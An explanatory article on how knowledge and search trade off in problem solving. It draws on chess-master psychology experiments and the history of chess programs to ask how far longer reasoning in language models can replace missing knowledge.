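# Knowledge and search as limits on reasoning models in open domains

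## What knowledge and search are, and how one can replace the other

In artificial intelligence and the psychology of thinking, knowledge and search are two routes to a good decision. Knowledge is what a problem solver has before starting on a problem, such as a memorised chess opening, a rule of thumb or a fact about the world. Search is going through possible moves, steps or answers before choosing one. Most problem solvers use both, and within limits more of one makes up for less of the other. A chess player who judges positions poorly can partly compensate by calculating further ahead, and one who judges them very well can manage with less calculation.

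Psychologists have studied the trade-off between knowledge and search in chess masters since the 1940s, and programmers have measured it in game-playing programs since around 1980. It matters again because of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their answers often improve when they write more, which raises the question of what knowledge the extra writing can replace. Search works over information the model already has, so it doesn't include lookup, which means fetching new facts from a website, a document or a tool.

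### Looking ahead in a game

Search is easiest to see in a two-player game such as chess. Suppose White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. A program plays out all nine pairs of moves and scores each resulting position in pawns, with a positive score meaning that White stands better. This score is called an evaluation, an estimate of how good the position is without looking further ahead. A simple program might do little more than count the pieces on each side.

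| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +4, +5 | +3 |
| B | +1, +6, +9 | +1 |
| C | +2, +5, +7 | +2 |

Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest number in its row. White then takes the move with the highest value, which is A. Move B can lead to the best position in the table, the +9, but Black has no reason to allow it. In a deeper tree, the program repeats this procedure, called minimax, working back from the end positions and taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

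The trouble is the size of the tree. Its depth is measured in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. An average chess position has about 35 legal moves, so four plies, or two moves by each side, lead to 35⁴ end positions, about 1.5 million. Six plies lead to about 1.8 billion.

A method called alpha-beta pruning cuts this down without changing the answer. Suppose the program has finished row A and found a value of +3. It turns to row B, and the first reply there scores +1. Black can now hold White to +1 or less after move B, so B cannot beat A, and the other two replies no longer matter. The same thing happens in row C after the +2. The program has scored five positions instead of nine. With *w* moves in every position and a depth of *d* plies, the smallest number of end positions that alpha-beta can get by with is

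*w*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *w*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round *d*/2 up and down to a whole number. Three moves and two plies give 5, as in the table. For chess at four plies the formula gives 1,225 + 1,225 − 1, or about 2,450, against the original 1.5 million.

That figure is the best case, and it depends on trying good moves first. If the program takes the rows in the order B, C, A and reads each from right to left, it has to score all nine positions. Simulations on trees with randomly placed scores suggest that alpha-beta behaves as if each chess position had about 13 moves, compared with about 6 when the order is perfect. *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* recommends running the program's evaluation on the candidate moves and sorting them, which can bring the order close to the good one. Real programs come fairly near the minimum number of positions scored. So even in a pure search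 method, a little knowledge about which moves look promising saves a great deal of work.

Search outside games has the same branching structure, but no opponent. John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), describe a puzzle that the AI pioneer Allen Newell used to study human problem solving. The solver must replace each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT with a different digit so that the sum is correct, given that D is 5. Ten letters appear, so blind search faces 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1, or 362,880, ways of assigning the remaining digits. Someone who thinks about columns and carries does far better. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T must be 0 and a 1 carries over. The next column adds L to itself plus that 1, so R is odd. The leftmost column adds G to 5 to make R, so R is more than 5, which leaves only 7 and 9. As Laird and Rosenbloom point out, the puzzle gets easier once the solver keeps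 track of carries and of odd and even numbers. The knowledge here is a better way of setting up the problem rather than a stored answer.

### The exchange rate between them

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, observe that perfect knowledge of a domain makes search unnecessary and that exhaustive search makes rules of thumb unnecessary. With a flawless evaluation, a player needs only to compare the positions one move away. A player who can follow every line to the end of the game needs no evaluation, because the rules determine who has won. Noughts and crosses is small enough to search exhaustively. Chess endings with up to seven pieces can be played by looking one move ahead, since tables now list the correct result for every such position, although computers filled those tables by exhaustive search. Junghanns and Schaeffer add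 that neither extreme is feasible in any game of real interest, so programs end up somewhere in between.

In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell mapped that middle ground on a graph of preparation against deliberation. Preparation means storing useful responses in advance and retrieving them when needed, and deliberation means working out a response on the spot. The vertical axis shows preparation, such as the number of rules in a system's memory, and the horizontal axis shows deliberation, such as the number of situations the system considers before it acts. Each system is a point on the graph. Systems that perform equally well lie along a curve that slopes down to the right, because a system with less preparation needs more deliberation to get the same result. Curves further from the origin represent better performance. Newell also drew curves connecting systems that require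 equal resources. The best design for a given level of resources is at the point where that level's curve just touches the highest performance curve it can reach.

To draw such curves from data, researchers need a scale of performance. Games have a good one in the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the expected score of A per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

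*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%. Solving the formula for the rating difference gives 400 × log₁₀(*E*/(1 − *E*)), where *E* is the expected score. If a new version of a program scores 80% against the old one, it is therefore stronger by 400 × log₁₀ 4, or about 240 points. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding a thousand points to every rating would not change any prediction.

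The exchange rate between knowledge and search is how much extra search gives the same improvement as a stated increase in knowledge. If performance *P* depends on knowledge *K* and search *S*, the exchange rate is (∂*P*/∂*K*) / (∂*P*/∂*S*), the gain from a little more knowledge divided by the gain from a little more search. On Newell's graph, which has knowledge on the vertical axis, this equals 1 divided by the steepness of the equal-performance curve, so the flatter the curve, the more search it takes to make up for a given loss of knowledge. In a hypothetical example, a better evaluation adds 120 Elo points to a program, and each doubling of the number of positions it examines adds 60. The better evaluation then gives the same gain as two doublings, or four times the search. If the program already searches so deeply that each further doubling adds only 30 points, the same evaluation gives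 the same gain as four doublings, or sixteen times the search.

So the amount of search needed to replace a given amount of knowledge can vary, even for one program playing one game. If the returns to search keep shrinking, Newell's curve flattens to the right, and where it is completely flat, no amount of search will replace the missing knowledge. Researchers first used chess, checkers and Othello programs to study whether real curves flatten, and where.

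Using stored knowledge also takes computation. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) proposed the program Soar as a model of human thought, from quick reactions to solving puzzles. Soar stores its knowledge as if-then rules. When no rule settles what to do, it searches for a way forward and saves the result as a new rule, so it can skip the search next time. But it also has to match its rules against the current situation, and *The Problem of Expensive Chunks* treats the computation this takes as separate from search. A large store of rules could in principle slow a system down more than it helps. This problem seems manageable in practice, at least sometimes. Laird and Rosenbloom report that one version of Soar learned more than 10,000 rules, and that for some applications matching did not slow down.

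### What a reasoning model does when it thinks longer

People face a similar choice. *Fundamental Mechanisms of Human Learning* (2025) contrasts habits, which take long practice to build but little effort to use, with deliberation, which involves simulating and comparing the outcomes of possible actions. Deliberation is demanding and tiring, and according to the paper, a person cannot run several simulations at once. Language models can run several in parallel.

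A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Its parametric knowledge is what it has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that must answer immediately has little to rely on except this knowledge and the question. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it may try an approach, note an intermediate result, find a contradiction and go back. Everything it writes becomes input for what it writes next, so the chain of thought works rather like scratch paper. The thinking budget is the amount of text the model may generate before it answers.

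A model can use more computation by running a single chain of reasoning for longer, or by sampling many separate attempts at the same question, in parallel if enough computers are available. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct is called coverage, or pass@k. If each attempt on a given question succeeds with probability *p*, coverage is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5%, coverage reaches about 92% after 50 attempts, but it stays at zero for any number of attempts if *p* is zero.

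Getting the question right also requires picking the correct answer out of the fifty, which coverage doesn't measure. A checker can do this. It is anything that determines whether a candidate answer is right, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer, but a correct answer that appears only 5% of the time will often be less common than a wrong one.

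Not every long chain of thought is search. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how language models represent options they have not yet chosen, distinguishes predictions that a system has stored from predictions that it builds at the moment of choice. Deliberation, in the paper's stronger sense, may involve examining candidate outcomes, evaluating them and choosing by comparison. The paper draws a parallel with rats, which often pause at a fork in a maze and turn towards each path. This looks like deliberation, but we can't tell from the pause alone what the brain is computing. Similarly, a model that writes ten pages before answering may compare alternatives in some of them and just recite what it had already stored in others.

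### Three jobs, and who does them

Any search requires proposing next steps, predicting what each would lead to, and judging the result. Chess programs and reasoning models divide this work very differently.

| Job | Chess program | Reasoning model with a proof checker | Reasoning model without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a step | The rules give every legal move | The network | The network |
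| Predict what follows | The rules give the exact new position | The checker shows what remains to prove | The network |
| Judge the result | The evaluation, or the rules once the game is over | The checker for a finished proof, the network for a partial one | The network |

A chess program that tries every legal move uses exact rules to generate moves and their resulting positions, so only its evaluation of those positions can be wrong, however far ahead it looks. A reasoning model without tools uses a single network to propose steps, predict their results and evaluate them, so any of these can be wrong. If each prediction is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and none are corrected, a chain of 50 predictions is entirely correct only about 60% of the time.

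A model's errors in proposing, predicting and judging may not be independent. If a model has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe together, it may suggest the combination, predict no harm from it and rate the plan highly, all because of the same error. But judging is often easier than proposing, as with a sudoku that can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A long chain of reasoning may also bring up two stored facts that contradict each other, exposing a mistake that a quick answer would have hidden. How much the overlap between the three jobs hurts has to be measured case by case.

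The overlap causes the least trouble in a closed domain, a task with known rules, a reliable checker, and all the needed facts in the problem statement. Chess and proving a precisely stated theorem from given axioms are both closed, though neither is necessarily easy. An open domain lacks at least one of the three conditions. A closed-book history question, which the model must answer from parametric knowledge alone, may have a reliable answer key, but the facts are not in the question, and recalling a fact is different from deriving it. A doctor choosing a treatment may lack all three conditions, because nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body, the patient's notes leave things out, and the outcome may take years to show. Most paid work is open in at least one of these ways.

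Researchers disagree about how far longer reasoning can make up for weak knowledge of the world in an open domain. Newell's curve may flatten early there, so that more thinking soon stops helping. Or a model may be able to infer so much from what it already knows, and catch so many of its own errors, that the curve keeps sloping down well past the point where human experts would have to gather more information.

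## How much chess masters know and how far they look ahead

De Groot (1978) did not find that chess masters win because they calculate further ahead than everyone else, although he had expected to, and many people had assumed it. He reports this in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the English version of his 1946 thesis.

### Thinking aloud over a chessboard

Adriaan de Groot was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an international chess player, so he had unusual access to the world's best players. His 22 subjects included six grandmasters, among them the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. The others were four masters, two Dutch women's champions, five strong club players he classed as experts, and five weaker players. He ran some sessions around a tournament in the Netherlands in 1938 and others on the ships that took players to Buenos Aires in 1939.

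Each player studied an unfamiliar position, usually from a real game, while thinking aloud, and then made a move as if in a tournament. This took about 15 minutes on average. De Groot wrote down what the players said and counted the moves they mentioned. The players considered only four or five different first moves on average, in positions that often allowed 35 or more.

One position gives the clearest comparison, because White can force a win in it. The winning move trades a strong attacking bishop for a knight, and many of the weaker players never mentioned it. The table below compares how five grandmasters and five experts did on this position, with averages in every row but the last.

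| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time, in minutes | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| All moves mentioned, for both sides | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Deepest line, in plies | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Score for the chosen move, player by player | 9, 9, 7, 9, 9 | 5, 6, 5, 5, 5 |

The grandmasters and experts looked about equally far ahead, but the grandmasters chose much better moves. De Groot judged that four of the grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game, while all five experts missed the chance. He concluded that a master's large store of experience lets them see at once what a position is about and which way to search.

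The finding on depth is weaker than it looks. The grandmasters' deepest lines ranged from 5 to 10 plies and the experts' from 3 to 10. With so few players, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the experts searching about 3.6 plies deeper to the grandmasters searching about 4.0 plies deeper, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of two or three plies. De Groot also says that the grandmasters didn't think as hard as they would have in a tournament, and that Alekhine gave little more than a summary of his thoughts, so the written record may omit some of the grandmasters' search.

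But the individual results do show that depth did not decide the scores here. Alekhine and the Estonian grandmaster Paul Keres looked only 5 plies ahead and scored 9, while two of the experts looked 9 and 10 plies ahead and scored 5.

### What a master remembers after five seconds

If masters win by knowledge, they should do better from the first moments of looking at a board. De Groot tested this by showing players a position for 2 to 15 seconds and asking them to reconstruct it. He used one player at each of four levels. Over 14 positions, Euwe, the grandmaster, and de Groot himself, the master, each earned 93% of the possible points, while an expert earned 68% and a weaker club player 51%.

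Once, the experimenter mistakenly set up a position with Black a piece down. De Groot, the subject, remembered the rest of the position and tried to work out where the missing bishop must be. He ruled out one square because the bishop would have attacked a pawn he knew was safe, and another because it would have blocked the queen. He knew more about how the pieces worked together than about which pieces were there.

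Strong players seem to remember chess positions well because they know chess, rather than because they have better memories in general. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed three players real positions and positions with the same pieces scattered at random. After seeing a real middlegame position of about 25 pieces for five seconds, a master put about 16 on the right squares, a good club player about 8 and a beginner about 4. On the random boards, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner did on real positions. In a second set of real positions, taken from a puzzle book and with no exchange of pieces in progress, the scores rose to 81%, 49% and 33%. The master recognised four of these nine positions but recalled them hardly better than the rest (83% against 79%), so he wasn't just remembering famous games.

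William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed the master's advantage to chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player stores and recognises as a unit. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, so a master who remembers 20 pieces in five chunks must store an average of four pieces in each. To see what the chunks contained, Chase and Simon filmed players copying a position that stayed in view. Pieces that a player placed after a single glance tended to stand close together, share a colour or defend one another. Pieces placed just before and just after a new glance had far fewer of these relations. In the memory test, pauses of more than about two seconds separated groups of related pieces in much the same way.

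Three players is a very small sample, and later experiments corrected one detail by showing that strong players recall random positions slightly better than weak ones. Chunks can explain this, because a few familiar patterns appear on a random board by chance, and stronger players, who know more patterns, spot more of them.

Simon and Kevin Gilmartin then used a computer simulation called MAPP to estimate how many chunks a master knows. As the Chess Programming Wiki describes it, MAPP starts from a conspicuous piece and checks whether the pieces around it form a pattern it has learned. If so, it stores a label for the pattern in short-term memory, which holds seven labels. It moves on to other pieces until the memory is full or nothing else stands out, then turns the labels back into pieces on squares. MAPP reconstructed positions with 73% accuracy. Simon and Gilmartin estimated that a player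 would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns to recall positions about as well as a master, and people often quote the estimate as 50,000.

The figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, since it comes from a simulation. It also depends on what counts as one pattern. People recall positions less well when the positions are mirrored, which suggests that chunks include the exact squares. If players stored only the relations between pieces, they would need far fewer chunks, because the same chunk could represent a castled king behind three pawns on either side of the board. Besides chunks, masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, according to an estimate based on an analysis of 76,562 games from 2008.

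### Holding's objection

Winning at chess takes more than a good memory for positions. Chase and Simon proposed that each chunk also brings possible moves to mind, much as a condition triggers an action in a computer program. The psychologist Dennis Holding doubted that this could explain chess skill, and argued in a 1985 book and a 1992 paper that strong players also search better. Gobet and Simon (1998) answer each of his objections in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*.

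Gobet and Simon accept two of the criticisms of the original theory, that it made chunks too small and that it couldn't explain how quickly players move a position into long-term memory. The chunks seemed small partly because Chase and Simon's players could hold only so many pieces in one hand. When Gobet and Simon replaced the board with a computer display, the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces. The revised theory adds templates, which are large familiar patterns with open slots. A player who recognises a common type of position can fill in just the details that vary.

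Holding's strongest evidence came from an experiment with random positions. Players from novice to expert first tried to recall the positions and then looked for the best move in them. Their recall was unrelated to their playing strength, but the stronger players still searched more effectively. If the board contained no familiar patterns, their advantage had to come from something other than recognizing them. Gobet and Simon reply that the board may have contained none at the start, but familiar patterns can appear once a player imagines a few moves. The player can use these patterns to find further moves, which can lead to more familiar patterns. A memory test on the original position would not detect patterns that appear later.

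That is a reasonable answer, and Chase and Simon had already said in 1973 that a master choosing a move is searching ahead. But it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any advantage in search could be due to recognition a few plies further on. Holding's alternative was called SEEK (for search, evaluation and knowledge). According to Gobet and Simon, it doesn't explain how a master finds a promising goal so quickly, or why the search then heads toward it.

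Both sides therefore agreed that masters search and that knowledge guides their search. They disagreed about whether strong players also have a skill in searching that their knowledge of patterns doesn't explain.

### Taking away the thinking time

Giving players less time is another way to find out what search contributes. A player has the same knowledge in a fast game as in a slow one, so a drop in the quality of play should come from searching less. The test is imperfect because a good player can look a few moves ahead even in a few seconds, and nobody can switch off a person's search as programmers can with some game programs.

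In a simultaneous display, one player takes on several opponents at once and has much less time for each game. Gobet and Simon cite such displays, along with speed chess, as evidence that recognition is enough to play reasonably well against weaker opponents. In the best-known case, Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000, played about half a dozen strong players at a time and performed only about 100 Elo points below his tournament level.

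A 100-point advantage raises a player's expected score from 50% to 64%, so the loss matters, even if it seems small for so much less thinking. Kasparov also had not stopped calculating. If he did a quarter of his usual search, he lost about 50 points each time his search was halved, which means search still contributed a respectable amount to his strength. If he did almost none, nearly all his strength came from knowledge. The result alone doesn't show how much he searched.

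Blitz chess is a harsher test because each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the usual time. In three sets of blitz tournaments, players' results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ratings. It doesn't follow that chess skill is 81% recognition and 19% search.

Suppose a player's strength in slow chess is *K* + *S*, where *K* is knowledge and *S* is skill at searching. Suppose also that the two vary equally from player to player, that their correlation is *ρ*, and that blitz measures *K* alone. Blitz results then account for a share

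(1 + *ρ*)/2

of the variation in slow chess. If knowledge and search skill are unrelated, the share is 50%. If their correlation is 0.62, it is 81%, even though search contributes exactly as much as knowledge. A high correlation between fast and slow play is just what we would expect if good players tend to be good at both.

A correlation is also unaffected by any loss that all players share. If the change to blitz made every player 300 points weaker, the gaps between them would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. Kasparov's displays are more useful here because they measure how much strength one player lost.

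Researchers also disagree about whom time pressure hurts most. In the same blitz tournaments, the gaps between players narrowed, as expected if strong players' advantage comes partly from search. The gaps narrowed less among stronger players, who therefore seem to rely more on recognition. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) tested the idea that strong players depend relatively heavily on fast processes. A discussion of the paper on a forum for Go players, *The Effects of Time Pressure on Skill*, notes, however, that blunders become more frequent in blitz, and that the increase matters more for skilled players because weaker players blunder often anyway. This difference may be partly arithmetic, since one extra blunder per hundred moves doubles the total for a player who usually makes one but adds only a tenth for a player who usually makes ten.

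Even the best players play better when they have more time. Researchers used a chess program to identify blunders by the same 23 grandmasters at different speeds, and found substantially more and larger ones in rapid games than in slow games. Playing rapid chess blindfold, without seeing the board, made no further difference. The effect of time is hard to reconcile with the idea that grandmasters gain little from looking ahead. But according to chunking theory, extra time also lets players imagine more positions in which they might recognise familiar patterns, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from search alone.

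### When stronger players do look further

By 1998 Gobet and Simon accepted that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, though not more widely. Stronger players don't always examine more positions, because a player who already knows how a position should go can stop early. *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, a popular article, reports figures from the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma in which masters rated around 2200 examined 52 positions, while international masters and grandmasters examined only 23.

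A later repeat of de Groot's experiment tested 22 players, from good club players to grandmasters, on two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and both groups searched much faster than players in the earlier studies. The results still supported de Groot overall, and they fit the idea that recognition speeds up search.

Stronger and weaker players differ more in how they search when positions are harder. When researchers gave three difficult positions to four players of different strengths, the stronger ones searched many more moves and looked much further ahead. De Groot's position may have been too easy to show this, at least for the grandmasters, who could recognise a clear advantage and stop calculating. Another experiment compared players' initial preferred moves with their final choices. Deliberation improved the choices of both experts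 and weaker players, on easy and hard problems.

All these chess studies of depth are limited because they count only the moves a player mentions. More recent work on a simpler game, a form of four-in-a-row, avoids this by fitting a model of search to the moves people play. It found that experienced players planned further ahead and remembered the board more accurately. The depth estimate depends on the model, however. If experts find a move by recognising a useful pattern that the model's evaluation lacks, the model may overestimate how far ahead they searched. Still, the result agrees with the chess experiments that used hard positions.

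The balance between knowledge and search also depends on the task. To solve a tactical chess puzzle, a player has to notice a promising idea, such as a trapped king, and then calculate whether it works. In experiments with such puzzles, skill at calculating distinguished successful from unsuccessful solvers better than knowledge of chess patterns did, over quite a wide range of playing strength. However, puzzle solvers know there is something to find, while a player in a real game first has to notice that the position is worth a long calculation.

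### Why knowledge and search grow together

De Groot found that even grandmasters seldom look at more than 100 continuations before they choose a move. How far 100 continuations reach depends on how many moves the player takes seriously at each step. If that number is *w*, then *N* continuations reach a depth of about

*d* = log *N* / log *w*.

A player who considers three serious moves at each step can look about 4 plies ahead by examining 100 continuations. With two moves at each step, the same number reaches between 6 and 7 plies, and with an average of one and a half, about 11. Learning to dismiss one more bad move per position lets a player look much further ahead without examining more continuations. Chess programs gain depth in the same way by trying good moves first, except that a person leaves most moves out altogether.

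This explains how stronger players can search deeper in one experiment and examine fewer positions in another. Better knowledge lets them follow a longer line with the same effort, or stop sooner when they already know the answer. Gobet's 1997 paper *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* adds that templates may make search easier. They let a player store information quickly, help when an imagined position starts to fade, and allow search through types of position as well as single moves. Search may also build knowledge, since a player who has worked out a combination once may recognise it the next time, much as Newell's program Soar saves the result of a search as a new rule.

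Knowledge can also misdirect search. When Saariluoma gave players positions with a short, unusual route to checkmate and a longer, familiar one, they tended to choose the familiar one. Similarly, many of De Groot's weaker players never considered giving up the attacking bishop, and calculating their other ideas more deeply would not have led them to that move. To find it by search alone, they would have had to try moves that looked bad to them. White had 56 legal moves in that position, so examining just two replies to each would have meant looking at 112 continuations, more than most grandmasters examine before choosing a move.

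## How chess programs traded depth for knowledge

A programmer can cut two plies from a chess program's search by changing one number, so programs allow a cleaner test of how much search improves play than human players do. In the early 1970s, however, more search did not seem a promising way to improve programs. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) notes that chess programs had made almost no progress since 1968 and that the best still played slightly worse than the median tournament player.

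Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, wrote this thesis under Newell's supervision. He blamed the standard design, in which a program searched to a fixed depth of about 5 plies and then evaluated the positions it reached.

### The horizon effect

A program that stops at a fixed depth treats anything beyond that depth as if it didn't exist. Suppose it searches 4 plies, and its opponent is about to win a trapped bishop worth three pawns. The program can push a pawn that the opponent has to capture first, and then do the same with a second pawn. That uses up all 4 plies, with two pawns lost and the bishop still on the board. The program scores this as −2, which is better than the −3 for losing the bishop. So it gives up the pawns, and then loses the bishop as well.

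Berliner called this the horizon effect. He showed that programs of the time made such errors even though they already followed captures past the fixed depth until the position seemed quiet. Searching deeper moves the horizon further away but doesn't remove it.

He instead used knowledge to choose what to search. When his program CAPS-II found that a line ended badly, it identified the cause and looked only for moves that dealt with it. It considered between 1.5 and 3 moves per position on average, and regularly reached 10 plies when the best programs reached 5. CAPS-II solved some deep puzzles that other programs could not, but failed on some puzzles that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved. It also lacked the knowledge to play a complete game well.

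### What an extra ply was worth

The programs that broke the deadlock had less chess knowledge than Berliner wanted, but they were much faster. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs built Belle, which used special circuits to generate moves and evaluate positions. In 1980, Belle tied for first place at the world computer championship with Chaos, one of the last programs that searched selectively, and then won the playoff convincingly. Within a few years, Belle had a master's rating.

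Thompson also measured the value of depth by having Belle play a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. Both copies had the same knowledge, so any difference in results had to come from the search. The 3-ply version scored only 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply version. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points in Thompson's first experiment, which covered depths from 3 to 8 plies. In the second, Thompson and Condon had every version from 4 to 9 plies play every other, and the average gain was 217 points.

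An extra ply meant examining about 5.5 times as many positions, so 246 points per ply equals 100 points per doubling of speed. Thompson estimated that 12 or 13 plies would be enough to compete for the world title. If he was right, chess programmers could mostly wait for faster hardware.

Each pair of versions played only 20 games. If the deeper version scores 15 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true score runs from 56% to 94%, an advantage of about 40 to 480 points. A fall in the value of a ply from 250 points to 150 could easily have gone unnoticed. Heinz estimates that detecting such a fall reliably takes at least 1,000 games per match. Only one of the earlier experiments he lists, with the program TechMate, had a match that long, and it included too few games at the longer thinking times to settle the question.

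### Berliner's forecast

Berliner had meanwhile built his own fast machine, Hitech, with Carl Ebeling and others at Carnegie Mellon University. It had 64 move-generating chips, one for each square of the board. Other circuits recognised patterns of pieces during the search. Before each search, a separate program analysed the position and chose which patterns the circuits should look for. This let Hitech use a good deal of chess knowledge without slowing down much.

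The plan had been to run a selective search on this hardware. But Berliner and McConnell (1994) recall in *B\* Probability Based Search* that Hitech played so well with ordinary alpha-beta that the plan soon faded. In 1988 Hitech became the first program with a recognised rating above 2400, the level of an international master.

To find out how much of this strength came from knowledge, Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell and Ebeling (1990) removed much of Hitech's chess knowledge and called the result Lotech. Six versions of each program, searching from 4 to 9 plies, all played one another. Their paper, *Measuring the Performance Potential of Chess Programs*, argues that there is a depth of "tactical sufficiency", at which a program detects enough short-term threats and captures to avoid simple disasters. Beyond that depth, a knowledgeable program beats a much less knowledgeable one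 nearly every time if both search equally deep, and a small increase in depth doesn't make up for the weaker program's lack of knowledge.

From this they predicted that more depth without more knowledge would "not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess" (quoted in Regan, *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*).

The data gave rather weak support for this. Each extra ply was worth 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech, so if anything Lotech was catching up as both searched deeper. But each pair of versions played only 16 games, so even that is uncertain. Andreas Junghanns, who studied the same question a few years later, declined in a newsgroup thread to draw any conclusions from the experiment, partly because one crucial data point was an estimate and another looked like an anomaly.

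Another team that had started at Carnegie Mellon made the opposite forecast in the same year. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues, including Campbell, projected that their machine Deep Thought would reach a rating of 3400 (no human has reached 2900) if it searched 14 or 15 plies and followed critical lines past 30.

### How much Deep Blue knew

Deep Thought's successor at IBM, Deep Blue, beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions per second, and people have often called the match a victory for brute force, which means searching huge numbers of positions with little knowledge to guide the search. Shortly before the match, DeCoste (1997) wrote in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* that he doubted brute force would be enough, because the benefit of extra depth seemed to shrink at around 10 plies.

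But Deep Blue had a lot of knowledge by then. DeCoste also mentions that its designers had said they were working more on knowledge than on search for the rematch. The evaluation circuits recognised more than 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400 when Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time since August 1996 on testing the machine and developing its chess knowledge.

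Human players never need some of this knowledge. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains that a chess computer does exactly what its evaluation rewards, so it sometimes makes strange moves that no person would consider. To prevent these moves, the team had to add knowledge that isn't in chess books. They also made the weight of each positional feature adjustable from software so they could correct weaknesses that appeared during a match.

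Berliner and his colleagues were forecasting the effect of depth without more knowledge, so Deep Blue's victory doesn't refute them. It does count against the pessimism that many readers would have taken from their forecast. A machine reached world-championship level in seven years while relying far more on speed than any human player does. Regan places the outcome between the two forecasts of 1990.

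The 1997 match doesn't show whether Deep Blue won because of its new knowledge or its new hardware, since IBM also doubled the machine's speed between the two matches. Six games are too few to show that the machine improved at all. Regan estimates the quality of play by comparing the moves with those chosen by a later, stronger program. By this measure, Deep Blue played at a rating of 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, each with a margin of error of about 200 points. Kasparov also contributed to the result by resigning the second game in a position he could have drawn and making a well-known opening mistake in the last game, which he lost in 19 moves.

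### The noisy oracle

It is hard to say how much search replaces a given amount of knowledge, because search has a natural unit, the ply, and knowledge doesn't. Junghanns and Schaeffer addressed this with what they called a noisy oracle. An oracle would give the correct answer for any position. If we add errors to its answers, the amount of error measures how much knowledge is missing, and we can then find how much search makes up for it.

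They used this measure to support a revised graph of the trade-off between search and knowledge in chess, Othello and checkers. In their model, each extra ply adds less than the one before, as experiments in Othello and checkers had already found. The practical consequences were also clear in checkers, where the program Chinook, which combined deep search with large endgame tables, lost its 1992 world championship match to Marion Tinsley by 4 wins to 2. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* that existing brute-force methods alone would not defeat human champions at a game as complex as checkers.

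Chess seemed to be the exception to diminishing returns from search. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) describes several earlier experiments in which a program scored roughly 80% against a copy searching one ply less, however deep both searched. If each extra ply always gives the same advantage, the equal-performance curve never flattens, and enough search can replace any amount of knowledge.

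Junghanns and his colleagues thought that searching deeper brought diminishing returns in chess as well, but that match scores hid this. Chess programs still made many mistakes, and games between two copies of a program were unusually long, so the copy that searched deeper had many chances to exploit the other's mistakes.

Suppose, for example, that each extra ply cuts a program's chance of making a losing mistake to a quarter of what it was. Suppose also that each game lasts 65 moves per side, the first losing mistake decides it, and a game without one is a draw.

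| Chance of a losing mistake per move, shallower copy | Same chance, deeper copy | Mistakes the extra ply prevents per 100 moves | Drawn games | Deeper copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4% | 12 | almost none | 81% |
| 4% | 1% | 3 | 4% | 79% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.75 | 44% | 67% |

Between the first row and the second, the number of mistakes that the extra ply prevents falls by three-quarters, but the score hardly changes. The deeper copy still makes a quarter as many mistakes as its opponent, and the game is long enough for one of the two copies to make one. The score drops only when mistakes become so rare that many games have none.

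Heinz was not convinced that Junghanns and his colleagues had proved their case statistically, so he ran a much larger experiment. Using Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, he played between 1,050 and 3,000 games for each pair of depths. The 7-ply version scored 72.5% against the 6-ply version, but the 12-ply version scored only 61.9% against the 11-ply version. The value of an extra ply had halved, from 169 rating points to 84. The deeper version's losses stayed close to 11%, while its wins fell from 55% to 36% and its draws rose from 36% to 52%. Haworth (2003) recalculated the confidence levels and found the evidence stronger than Heinz had claimed.

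An improvement in evaluation worth 169 points could therefore replace one ply of search at a depth of 7, but at least two plies at a depth of 12. If each ply multiplies the number of positions by 5.5, as Thompson assumed, searching two plies deeper means examining about 30 times as many positions.

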